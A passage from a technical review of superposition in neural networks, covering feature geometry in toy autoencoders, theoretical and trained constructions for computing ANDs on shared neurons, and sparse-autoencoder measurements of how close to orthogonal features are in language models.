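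Prieto and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping the data fixed and changing only the number of dimensions. They generated twelve features with the cyclic correlations of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, a ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network does. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in six opposite pairs, which require at least six dimensions. With twelve dimensions, all the features were orthogonal.

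This favours the cost view more than the paper's emphasis suggests. If overlap between correlated features were valuable in itself, the network would have kept it when it had dimensions to spare. Instead, the network records the structure of the data because doing so minimises error when it has too few dimensions. But layers in superposition normally have too few dimensions, and weight decay, which most language models are trained with, has a similar effect even when dimensions are less scarce.

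Rare and nearly independent features favour arrangements that keep overlap small or negative, provided that a nonlinear readout can remove the remaining interference. Strong correlations, few dimensions and weight decay favour arrangements that reflect the correlations in the data. Both kinds of arrangement can occur in one network. In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words despite their overlaps, while another 4,073 words needed the ReLU. They do not have a general rule for which mechanism dominates.

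The shape of a feature arrangement is not enough to determine which mechanism produced it. Independent features in the toy autoencoder form a triangle, the same shape that Ivanov and colleagues read as a sign that "rock", "paper" and "scissors" are related. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether features that lie close together also occur together.

Even a circle that fits the meaning of its members may not come from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, showing it each pair of numbers only once so that no two numbers were correlated. The numbers still formed circles because the network represented each one with sines and cosines, which it used to add. The network got 94% of the sums right when the researchers kept only the sines and cosines in each number's vector, and 3% when they removed only those.

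## Can a network compute with concepts that share neurons?

Most of the networks in the previous section only had to reproduce their input. A layer inside a larger network also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "a dog and a piano" from "dog" and "piano". A layer computes in superposition if it evaluates more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

Storing a feature only requires that a readout can recover it later. Computing with it is harder, because interference enters the calculation. For on-off inputs, one neuron can compute the AND of two concepts as

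x₁ AND x₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Suppose the reading of each concept can be wrong by up to 0.4. A threshold of ½ still detects each concept correctly. But if both concepts are present and each reads 0.6, the AND neuron outputs 0.2. If only one is present and the readings are 1.4 and 0.4, it outputs 0.8, so it responds more strongly when the AND is false. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires every reading to be within a small error ε of the true value on every input.

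Elhage and colleagues trained the first small example of a network that computes with features that share neurons in 2022. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the network had to output the absolute value of each of m sparse features, which could be positive or negative, with fewer than m hidden neurons. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network needs two neurons per feature if the features don't share any. The features in the trained network shared neurons, and Elhage and colleagues traced how several neurons together computed one output. Their example shows that sharing is possible, but it doesn't provide a rule for how many neurons a task needs.

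### All pairwise ANDs on shared neurons

Hänni and colleagues study the task of computing the AND of every pair of m concepts. With one neuron per pair, 10,000 concepts would require about 50 million neurons. A network needs far fewer if only a few concepts are active at once.

In this construction, each neuron connects to a random subset of the concepts with weight 1 and has a bias of −1. Its output stays at zero unless at least two concepts in its subset are active. To read the AND of two concepts, the readout averages the outputs of all neurons that connect to both.

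For example, if each of 10,000 neurons is connected to each concept with probability 0.1, a concept reaches about 1,000 neurons, two concepts share about 100, and three share about 10. The table shows the reading for "dog and piano" when three concepts are active.

| Active concepts | Outputs of the 100 shared neurons | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, piano and one other | 1 at 90 neurons, 2 at 10 | 1.1 |
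| Dog and two others | 0 at 81 neurons, 1 at 18, 2 at 1 | 0.2 |
| Three others | 0 at 97 neurons, 1 at 3 | 0.03 |

A threshold of 0.6 separates the first case from the other two, so 10,000 neurons can evaluate all 50 million ANDs. Interference can only raise a reading, so a true AND is always detected. But if too many concepts are active, false ANDs can also exceed the threshold. For example, a dog and ten concepts other than a piano give an average of about 1, the same as a dog and a piano alone.

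The theorem assumes that the number of active concepts k stays fixed as m grows. It sets the connection probability to (log m)²/√n and needs on the order of (log m)⁸/ε² neurons, so the width grows only like a power of log m. This is fewer than one neuron per pair of concepts only when m is very large. For 10,000 concepts, (log m)⁸ alone is about 52 million, slightly more than the number of pairs. The example above needs far fewer neurons because the proof uses wide safety margins.

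These numbers assume that each input concept has its own input line. If the inputs already share neurons, the layer first has to read each concept, which it can do by merging the readout into its input weights. The paper gives two widths for this case, √m in a theorem and m^(2/3) in the abstract, both up to factors of log m. A rough estimate for this construction supports m^(2/3). With a connection probability near 1/√n, each neuron adds up readings for about m/√n concepts, and each reading is off by about 1/√n. If the errors have random signs, their sum is about

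√(m/√n) × 1/√n = √m / n^(3/4),

which stays small only if n is larger than m^(2/3).

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a suitable linear readout can recover the AND of any two concepts from a layer with random, untrained weights. The readout gives a neuron a positive weight if both concepts push it in the same direction and a negative weight if they push it in opposite directions. If at most one of the concepts is present, the two groups of neurons have the same average output, so their contributions cancel. If both are present, the positively weighted group has the higher average because its inputs reinforce each other.

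This result weakens a common kind of evidence, the linear probe, because a probe trained on a layer may find an AND that the network never uses. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Marks (2024) found that probes on language models could read the exclusive OR of arbitrary pairs of concepts.

### Correcting errors between layers

As a deep network passes results from layer to layer, the errors can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore place an error-correction layer after each AND layer. This layer gives every concept a new random codeword, which is +1 or −1 on about √(n/k) neurons and zero elsewhere. It reads all the concepts, adds up their new codewords in proportion to the readings, and rounds the total at each neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.

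Rounding completely removes the error at a neuron if the error is below 1/3. The rounding function is a staircase with four steps, each the difference of two ReLUs. It therefore takes eight ReLUs per neuron, regardless of the number of concepts, whereas the earlier method of levelling off each reading separately took an additional ReLU for every concept. Rounding fails at a neuron if several active concepts push the total above 2 or below −2, but this rarely happens because the codewords are so sparse.

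The estimate for AND layers also applies to the new codewords, so a layer of n neurons can clean up at most about n^1.5 concepts, ignoring factors of log m. For 4,096 neurons, n^1.5 is 262,144, so the earlier example with a million concepts would not fit.

A network that alternates AND layers with error-correction layers can carry out a logical circuit with m operations per layer, using a width of about m^(2/3) × k². The circuit can have any depth up to a fixed power of m. The network computes it correctly on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which at most k concepts are active at every step.

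Evidence that real networks correct errors in this way is weak. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments by Heimersheim and Mendel, who found plateaus around the activation vectors of the language model GPT-2 small. Within a plateau, small changes to the vector barely affected the output.

### How many ANDs can n neurons compute?

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study a network that must compute m′ particular ANDs in a given order and pass them on in superposition. Their lower bound comes from counting tasks. An architecture that can perform many different tasks needs a different parameter setting for each one, so its parameters must contain enough bits to distinguish the tasks.

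Each of the m′ outputs can be the AND of any two of the m concepts, which gives m(m − 1)/2 choices. For a million concepts, specifying one AND takes about 38.9 bits, so specifying a million takes about 38.9 million bits. If the network stores these bits in a single n-by-n weight matrix with 8 bits per weight, it needs about 2,200 neurons.

Storing concepts takes far fewer neurons than computing with them. Recording which two of the million concepts are active takes 38.9 bits, which fits in 39 on-off neurons. The layer only has to hold the pair that is active now, whereas the weights have to hold every pair the network might need to combine.

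Computing m′ features generally requires on the order of m′ log m′ bits of parameters. With square weight matrices, a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, the network requires on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. A network of n neurons can therefore compute at most about n²/log n features, although it can represent exponentially many.

The lower bound also covers networks that make mistakes on some fraction of inputs, provided that any two tasks differ on more than twice that fraction. Without this condition, the bound can fail. For example, if the inputs are random pairs from a million concepts and the task has a million ANDs, only one input in 500,000 makes any AND true. A network that always outputs zero would almost always be right, and it needs no parameters.

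Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit, with on the order of √m′ × log m′ neurons. Each AND gets its own random codeword. For "dog and piano", both "dog" and "piano" connect to every neuron in that codeword, and a bias of −1 makes each of these neurons compute the AND separately. A second step averages over the codeword, writes the result in a new codeword and removes the noise with a threshold. This step reads the old codewords with an m′-by-n matrix and writes the new ones with an n-by-m′ matrix. Because there is no threshold between the two matrices, the designer can multiply them in advance. The network contains only their n-by-n product, so it doesn't need a neuron for each AND.

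This scheme becomes noisy if one concept appears in many ANDs, because that concept then connects to a large part of the layer. Adler and Shavit use it only for concepts that appear in at most m′^(1/4) ANDs, or 31 when m′ is a million. Each more widely used concept keeps one codeword for all its ANDs, as in the construction of Hänni and colleagues. ANDs that combine a widely used concept with a rarely used one need another method.

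The finished network makes no errors and can be chained to any depth, but the basic version allows only two active concepts. Allowing k active concepts multiplies the number of neurons by about k2ᵏ log m. For k = 10, k2ᵏ alone is 10,240. Some limit on the number of active concepts is probably unavoidable. Adler and Shavit note that without one, computing ANDs in a single layer with even slight superposition would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a standard assumption in complexity theory.

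The table compares the widths for a fixed number of active concepts.

| Network | ANDs | Neurons, ignoring log factors |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per AND | All pairs of m concepts | m²/2 |
| Hänni and colleagues, one layer with separate inputs | All pairs of m concepts | Constant |
| Hänni and colleagues, deep network | m per layer | m^(2/3) |
| Adler and Shavit's construction | m′ | √m′ |
| Adler and Shavit's lower bound | m′ | √m′ |

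The example in the second row computes 50 million ANDs with 10,000 neurons, while the calculation above requires about 12,000 for that many ANDs in a given order. This is consistent with the lower bound because the bound limits parameters, and it limits neurons only when every weight matrix is n by n. The one-layer construction reads each AND with a separate vector of 10,000 weights, so its readout contains far more than n² numbers. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that an earlier one-layer construction, by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, uses fewer neurons than their bound for this reason. In the deep network, the outputs must also share the n neurons, and the width of m^(2/3) is above the limit.

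### The dispute over compressed computation

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training produces them. In 2025, Braun and colleagues seemed to have an example of training that does. They trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features, as a test case for methods that split a network's weights into separate mechanisms. Its loss was lower than that of a network that computes 50 of the functions exactly and none of the others.

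Bhagat and colleagues re-examined the network in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) and attributed the gain to noisy labels. The original model placed the 100 features along random, nearly orthogonal directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection added the layer's input to its output. The effect was the same as changing the target from ReLU(x) to

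y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the mixing matrix M adds a little of each feature to the outputs for other features. The network could lower its loss by reproducing part of Mx without computing any additional ReLUs.

Several results support this explanation. Without the mixing matrix M, the network did no better than simple baselines, and a larger M improved performance up to a limit. Its neurons' weights lay mostly in the space of M's 50 strongest directions. Bhagat and colleagues also built a network from M alone, which beat the original baseline and had a similar pattern of losses. But its weights looked different from the trained ones and it did not fully match the trained network's loss, so the explanation is not certain, and the paper's title rightly includes "probably".

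In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) returned to the task without the residual connection. Each of the 100 features is zero on 98% of inputs and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1, so two are active on average. With the usual squared error, the network still learned only 50 of the features. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well.

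Sharing neurons can't lower this network's minimum squared error, at least when only one positive feature is active at a time. If we switch on each feature alone at strength 1 and write its 100 outputs as a row, a perfect network would produce the 100-by-100 identity matrix. With only 50 neurons, the network can only produce a matrix of rank 50 or less, which differs from the identity by a total squared error of at least 100 − 50 = 50. A network that computes 50 features and outputs zero for the rest already reaches this minimum, with 50 errors of size 1. Sharing could lower the toy autoencoder's squared error because its ReLU came after the readout and could remove interference there.

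The fourth power favours many small errors over a few large ones. One error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 10,000 errors of 0.1, compared with 100 under squared error. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave the same kind of solution as 4. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided the standard deviation of the 100 features' errors by their mean. This ratio was between 0.028 and 0.046 for every tested exponent above 2, and 0.999 for squared error. It would be 1 if half the features had no error and the other half all had the same error.

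*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* reports a similar contrast in 400 small networks. After training on squared error, interference under the best linear readout was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum, and at least one concept had no reliable linear readout even with only one concept active. After training on the fourth power of the error, interference was within 0.02% of the minimum. As the networks grew to 400 neurons, the number of active concepts at which linear detection first failed rose from 4.5 to 10.5.

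### The code that training found

The network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim learned a sparse binary code. Its weights from features to neurons fall into two separate groups, large positive weights that average 0.34 and small negative weights that average −0.02. A feature's codeword is the set of neurons to which it has large weights. Each codeword has 5 to 7 neurons, averaging 5.5, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

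A feature with strength 1 puts about 0.34 on each neuron in its codeword and −0.02 on the others, and the ReLU turns the negative values into zero. A feature with strength −1 puts −0.34 on its codeword neurons, so they output zero, and adds only 0.02 to the rest. Each neuron in the codeword therefore computes the feature's ReLU separately, and the decoder combines the copies.

Errors arise when two active features share a neuron. If one feature has strength 1 and the other −1, their contributions to the shared neuron cancel, and a feature with five neurons loses about a fifth of its signal. Such overlaps are hard to avoid. For 50 neurons and K = 5, the Johnson bound allows up to 120 codewords that share at most one neuron, but 100 codewords averaging 5.5 neurons already contain about as many pairs of neurons as the whole layer.

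Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the codewords identify the features by moving the activations produced by one feature to the codeword neurons of another. They did this for every pair of features with codewords of equal length. The decoder's largest output was always the feature whose codeword received the activations, so the positions of the active neurons identify the feature, and their exact values matter little. The test activated one feature at a time, so it did not measure interference between active features.

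The decoder is nearly a scaled version of the pseudoinverse readout, with a cosine of 0.996 between the two matrices. Training shrinks its outputs, so when a single positive feature is active, the network outputs about 81% of that feature's true strength. This adds a small error to the active feature but reduces interference with all the inactive ones.

Given the codewords, three numbers describe most of the network: the weight on a codeword's neurons, the weight on all other neurons, and a scale for the pseudoinverse decoder. With these numbers fitted to the trained codewords, the fourth-power loss is 1.13 times that of the trained network. By comparison, a network that ignores half the features has 28 times the trained loss, or 26 times if a constant is added to the ignored outputs.

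Designed codewords can also replace the trained ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim generated random codes, some of which used every neuron equally often. They then swapped connections between codewords whenever this did not increase the sum of the squared overlaps. The best designed code had K = 5, used all neurons equally and had reduced overlaps. Its loss was 1.12 times the trained loss.

| Codewords and input weights | Decoder | Loss relative to trained network |
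|---|---|---|
| Random, K = 5 | Pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
| Random, K = 5, overlaps reduced | Pseudoinverse | 1.36 |
| Equal use of neurons, K = 5 | Pseudoinverse | 1.67 |
| Equal use of neurons, K = 5, overlaps reduced | Pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Trained codewords, two weight values | Pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Trained codewords, two weight values | Trained separately | 1.06 |
| Trained codewords, every weight fitted | Pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
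| Fully trained | Pseudoinverse | 1.15 |
| Fully trained | Fully trained | 1.00 |

When all neurons are used equally often, the total overlap between codewords is fixed, so the swaps can only spread it more evenly. That alone lowers the loss from 1.67 to 1.12, which is expected because the loss penalizes the worst cases most.

The remaining 12 or 13% is only partly understood. The weights within a codeword are not uniform, and forcing them to be equal makes the network worse. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about 67% of the variation. But the weights vary almost as much in a designed code where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, so unequal use cannot fully explain the variation. The decoder also differs slightly from the pseudoinverse in ways nobody has explained. The decoder's form matters less than the 1.15 in the table suggests,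 because a network trained from the start with a pseudoinverse decoder reached 1.05.

A network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons spread its errors almost as evenly, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not check whether it used binary codewords, so it is unclear how far the result extends. They call the resemblance to the random sparse codes of Hänni and colleagues suggestive rather than exact, because those codes compute ANDs of on-off concepts, while this network computes ReLUs of graded ones.

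### Learned Bloom filters

In the 2026 post *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson reports finding a similar code in a different task. The input is a weighted sum of vectors for k tokens from a large vocabulary. The network has to give those k tokens equal probability, whatever their weights, and give all other tokens zero probability. It therefore has to identify the active tokens and discard their strengths, whereas the network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim has to preserve the strengths.

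The trained network gives each token a sparse binary codeword. Neurons shared by several active tokens start with higher values than the others, and the hidden layer brings all of them down to about the same level. This produces something close to an OR of the codewords, and the output layer scores each token by how much of its codeword is on. Like a Bloom filter, the network occasionally makes a false match, when all of an absent token's neurons are on. It then divides the probability about equally among k + 1 tokens instead of the k active ones. Absent tokens with all but one of their neurons on get much less probability.

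Gibson points out that overlap between active codewords helps reduce false matches. The more neurons the active tokens share, the fewer neurons are on in total, and the less likely those neurons are to cover an absent token's codeword. However, large overlaps across the whole vocabulary would still cause false matches.

As in the other network, the weights within a codeword vary, and the designed version does not fully match the trained one. Gibson's account explains why false matches are rare but not why the probabilities of the active tokens are so nearly equal. According to the post, there is no evidence that large language models use Bloom filters.

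### Codes read from the signs of weights

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) tested whether gradient descent finds the method used in Adler and Shavit's construction. To look for codes in trained networks, they sorted weights into positive, negative and zero, largely ignoring their sizes, and searched for a pattern they call a feature channel. For "x₃ AND x₆", for example, both inputs would have positive weights to the same few neurons, and each of those neurons would compute the AND.

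They found such patterns much more often than chance would produce in small networks, mostly with one hidden layer, trained on logical formulas. For formulas that combine ANDs of unnegated inputs with OR, they could recover the formula from the weights alone. The trained neurons compute a soft version of AND, ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − b), where b need not be 1.

In this work, each output has a codeword, and all the inputs to that AND share it. In the construction of Hänni and colleagues, each input has a codeword, and each AND uses the neurons where two inputs' codewords overlap. Results from the 50-neuron ReLU network cannot distinguish the two schemes, because each of its outputs depends on only one input.

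Adler and colleagues also made the formulas longer while keeping the network the same size. Accuracy broke down when the network could no longer fit the codewords it needed, and the network did not appear to switch to another method. They argue that this gives a mechanistic reason for the link between a network's size and the complexity of the tasks it can learn, though their evidence comes from small Boolean networks.

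Networks can also compute with shared neurons without using sparse codewords. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a small network for the all-pairs AND task, in a setting with a limited number of neurons but plenty of parameters.

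## How close to orthogonal are features in trained language models?

Researchers choose the features of a toy autoencoder, but they don't know the true features of a language model. They have to estimate the feature directions, usually with a sparse autoencoder, before they can measure the angles between them, and the estimation method affects those angles.

A sparse autoencoder computes feature strengths using the probe vectors in its encoder, then reconstructs the activations from the directions in its decoder. Reported cosines are usually between these decoder directions, which together form a dictionary.

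An autoencoder can explain most of the variation in activations and still miss the true feature directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They trained four types of autoencoder with the right dictionary size and sparsity. Three types explained about 67% of the variation but found almost none of the true directions. One of them matched 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, keeps exactly 20 features per input and found 99.9% of the directions, so the task was solvable. When they made some features much rarer than others, as in language, all four types explained about 71% of the variation. TopK then found 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them for frequent features.

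The test may be too harsh, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions is more crowded than the 160 in 2,304 dimensions that the same researchers used for a language model. But reconstruction was also a poor guide in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger synthetic benchmark, where the autoencoders that best matched the true directions reconstructed the activations poorly.

### Token vectors in the output layer

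The output layer has one known vector for each token in the vocabulary, so it needs no autoencoder. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) treats each token as a feature and measures the overlaps between these vectors.

The prediction comes from a toy autoencoder in which the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α. If the network represents only the most frequent features, its loss comes from the features it ignores. For α above 1, this loss falls roughly as 1/n^(α−1), where n is the network's width. If the network represents all the features, its loss comes mostly from interference between them. The cosine between two features is typically about 1/√n, so the squared error is about 1/n, and doubling the width should halve the loss. This holds for a wide range of frequency distributions, though the loss falls faster when α is above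 1.5.

The two cases differ sharply for language, where α is close to 1. Loss would barely fall with width if models ignored most tokens, but would fall as 1/n if they represented all of them. Liu and colleagues examined four families of models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared cosine between token vectors fell roughly as 1/n. They also fitted

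loss = C/n^a + a constant,

where the constant includes the unpredictability of language itself. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the first term. For the Chinchilla models, from an earlier study of model size and loss, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

We can learn little about training from the overlaps alone, because random directions also have a mean squared cosine of 1/n and, by the Welch argument, it can hardly be lower when tokens far outnumber dimensions. The angles also depend on the choice of inner product, which Park and colleagues showed to be ambiguous in this layer. Tokens are also only a stand-in for the concepts that a model represents.

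The loss exponent is better evidence, but it does not rule out causes other than overlap. Wider models usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues expect an exponent near 1 only if the loss from limited depth shrinks at a similar rate. They also cite a model in which loss falls as 1/n because many parameters do the same task and their noise averages out, though they think it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary. A direct test would vary superposition at fixed width and depth. Liu and colleagues did this in the toy network, where more superposition gave lower loss, but not in language models.

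### Features that are active together

Inside a model, an average over the whole dictionary can hide what happens to features that occur together. Costa and Tolooshams compared the two in the language model Pythia-160M. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the activations of layer 8, with about 40 features active at a time. They used four types:

- TopK keeps the 40 largest readings on each input.
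- BatchTopK keeps the largest readings across a batch of inputs, so the number per input varies.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.
- Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activations by itself.

In their most restricted version, the encoder reads each feature with that feature's decoder direction, all directions have length 1, and there is no bias. During training, the dictionary as a whole became less orthogonal, as its total squared overlap rose. Squared effective interference, which also accounts for how often and how strongly two features are active together, fell from its peak. Pairs that were often strongly active together moved towards orthogonality, ending up with cosines near zero or slightly negative.

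The restricted encoder explains this. Suppose features 1 and 2 are active with strengths z₁ and z₂, and these strengths give the best possible reconstruction. Whatever the reconstruction leaves out is then orthogonal to both directions, so the reading of feature 1 is

z₁ + z₂ cos(w₁, w₂).

But without a bias, the encoder uses this reading as z₁, so the second term must be zero and the directions must be orthogonal. Inputs that activate only one of the two features don't impose this constraint.

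A more flexible encoder reduces this pressure. A bias can subtract the average interference, though not its variation from input to input. A gain, which rescales the probe, can also correct the average reading. If a feature has an average strength of 1 and the others add 0.25 to its reading, a gain of 0.8 brings the reading back to 1. With a separate encoder, each feature's probe can be nearly orthogonal to the other features' directions, even if those directions overlap with the feature's own direction.

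| Encoder | Result in Pythia-160M |
|---|---|
| Same directions as decoder, no bias or gain | Features often active together have cosines near or below 0 |
| Bias added | More positive overlap; bias close to prediction (average mismatch 0.04–0.05 for TopK and BatchTopK, 0.11–0.14 for the others) |
| Gain added | More positive overlap; gain close to prediction (mismatch 0.03–0.06 and 0.11–0.15) |
| Separate directions | Most positive overlap; probes nearly orthogonal to the directions of features active at the same time |

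With separate directions, positive and negative interference together amounted to 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length. Subtracting the negative interference from the positive left a net contribution of 15–25%.

Random directions would produce a total at least as large as the 40–50%. In 768 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of 0.0288, so with 40 equally strong features the total would be 39 × 0.0288, or about 112%. If the strengths followed an exponential distribution, it would be about 56%. But the positive and negative parts would nearly cancel for random directions, so the net 15–25% means that features active together tend to point in similar directions.

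It is harder to tell whether this tendency comes from Pythia or from the autoencoder, because changing only the encoder changes it. The explanation of the encoder's effect is convincing because the same pattern appeared in all four types. The effect also means that a cosine between two decoder directions partly measures how much freedom the encoder has. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives an older example, in which a feature's probe and its decoder direction had an average cosine of only 0.57. The cosine was lower for features with close neighbours, as expected if their probes have to avoid those neighbours.

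### Forcing features apart

Some researchers add a term to the autoencoder's loss that penalises overlap between features. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) does this to try to correct two faults of ordinary sparse autoencoders. In feature absorption, a feature such as "starts with E" stops responding to "elephant" because the more specific "elephant" feature also encodes the first letter. In feature composition, the autoencoder learns one feature for "red square" instead of separate features for "red" and "square". Both faults reduce the number of active features, so a sparsity constraint encourages them.

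Both faults also create overlap. If "red" and "square" are orthogonal, a "red square" direction halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each. OrtSAE finds each feature's largest cosine with any other feature, squares it, and penalizes the average over all features. To save computation, it randomly splits the 65,536 features into eight groups at each step and compares features only within a group. Because the cosines are signed, the penalty doesn't push opposite directions apart.

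On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 70 features active at a time, OrtSAE found 9% more distinct features than traditional autoencoders. It also reduced absorption by 65% and composition by 15%, and did 6% better at removing spurious correlations. Its reconstruction was slightly worse than BatchTopK's, and other tests showed little difference.

The average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour was 2.7 times lower than with BatchTopK and approached the level of random directions. For 65,536 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, that level is about 0.09, which would put BatchTopK at roughly 0.24. Crowding alone cannot explain 0.24, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that even a billion features in a model of this size would raise the random level to only about 0.15. The excess must come from related directions, either because the model represents related concepts with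 related directions or because the autoencoder learned redundant features.

The fall in absorption is good evidence that some of the excess overlap was redundant. But the penalty also reduces meaningful overlap, such as that between features for neighbouring months. Costa and Tolooshams object to purely geometric measures partly for this reason. OrtSAE's gains therefore do not show that all the overlap it removed was an error. The low cosine similarity between its features also does not show that Gemma's own features are nearly orthogonal, because the penalty produced it.

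Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, penalise the squared entries of the Gram matrix, which includes all pairs instead of only nearest neighbours. This penalty alone does not rule out duplicates, because two copies of a local code also minimise it when directions have fixed length. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises the product of one feature's probe with another feature's direction. This is closer to what an accurate readout needs, because Garg and colleagues showed that the directions themselves may overlap.

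Changing the inner product can also make features look more orthogonal. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the inner product with the inverse of the dictionary's frame operator, which stretches the space until the directions spread evenly. For any dictionary that spans the space and whose features all have equal leverage, the average squared cosine then equals the Welch minimum. A low average under this inner product is therefore weak evidence about the model, although a particular pair can still have an unusual cosine.

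### Directions that stay near their random start

Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether an autoencoder needs the right directions to score well. They kept every decoder direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 to its random starting point while the encoder trained freely. They used BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features, of which 160 were active at a time. A language model could describe these features almost as reliably as those of a fully trained autoencoder, with a score of 0.88 compared with 0.90. The table gives three other scores.

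| Decoder directions | Variation explained | Concept detection with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Cosine to start at least 0.8 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Cosine to start at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |

Guessing scores 0.5 on concept detection. The editing test changes feature strengths to make the model say, for instance, that Paris is in Japan, without changing which language it says Parisians speak. For the last row, the researchers drew random directions with the same spread as the activations.

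Near-random directions did about as well as trained ones at editing and somewhat worse on the other measures. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a given true direction lies within the allowed range of any starting point is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that standard scores are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has found a model's features.

However, the control is not fully random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a true feature that is orthogonal to the start, which is 29 times the typical cosine between random directions in this space. Reconstruction and editing scores fell when the researchers reduced or removed the directions' freedom to move from their starts, so the learned part of the directions probably matters. Concept detection depends on the encoder, which remained trainable, and fixing the encoder at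 random instead lowered that score to 0.638.

Despite these reservations, the scores are not a reliable test of angles. In an ordinary training run, an autoencoder explained 80% of the variation after 5% of the steps, when most of its directions had barely moved, and 86% at the end. An autoencoder can therefore score well while many of its cosines still reflect the random start.

### Features that fill a plane

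The features discussed so far each have a single direction. Costa and Tolooshams cite work by Engels and colleagues (2025) on cyclic features in language models, such as the days of the week and the months of the year. Representing a cycle takes at least two dimensions, with each day or month at a position on a circle.

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle around the origin, the cosine is 0.62 between neighbouring days, −0.22 between days two apart and −0.90 between days three apart. These overlaps reflect the order of the days. They would suggest strong interference if the days were treated as seven separate features, but usually only one position on the circle is active.

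The cosines also depend on how many directions the autoencoder assigns to the circle. With 12 evenly spaced directions, neighbours have a cosine of 0.87, and with 50 they have a cosine of 0.99, even though the model is the same. A penalty like OrtSAE's would favour four directions at right angles, whose largest signed cosine is zero. Each of the four would respond to a range of days rather than a single day.

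For such features, it makes more sense to measure the angle between whole planes. The planes for days and months are orthogonal if every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other. This measurement does not depend on which directions the autoencoder learns within each plane, as long as they span the right plane.

### When is one dictionary the right one?

The features an autoencoder finds can depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders for Pythia-160M that differed only in those weights. They paired the features of one autoencoder with those of another and measured the average cosine similarity of the pairs. It fell with larger dictionaries or more active features, and rose with longer training. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders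 Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, also doubt that autoencoders find a unique and complete list of features.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask under what conditions such a list would exist. They assume that:

- every activation vector is an exact sum of at most k feature directions with non-negative strengths;
- every combination of k features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths;
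- no combination of up to 2k directions comes close to cancelling.

They then prove that no dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than k features per input. A dictionary with fewer directions needs at least 2k features on some input, and a dictionary with the same number of directions and the same k must be the original. For example, if a model has 1,000 features with at most 10 active per input, any exact dictionary of 999 directions must use at least 20 of them on some input.

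Peng and colleagues explain the idea by imagining a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day. A single word for "sidewalk tree" saves space, but describing a tree elsewhere takes that word plus another for "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better once the two occur in enough different combinations.

The theory doesn't require the features to be nearly orthogonal. Its third assumption is that a combination of features is at least γ times as long as the vector of their strengths. The cosine between two features can therefore be at most 1 − γ², which is 0.75 when γ = ½.

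The third assumption excludes some plausible arrangements. It rules out the opposite pairs that toy autoencoders learned, because opposite directions cancel at equal strengths. Covering a plane with non-negative strengths takes at least three directions in it, and three directions in a plane always have a combination that cancels. So when k is at least 2, the theory cannot describe a full plane with a fixed set of directions inside it.

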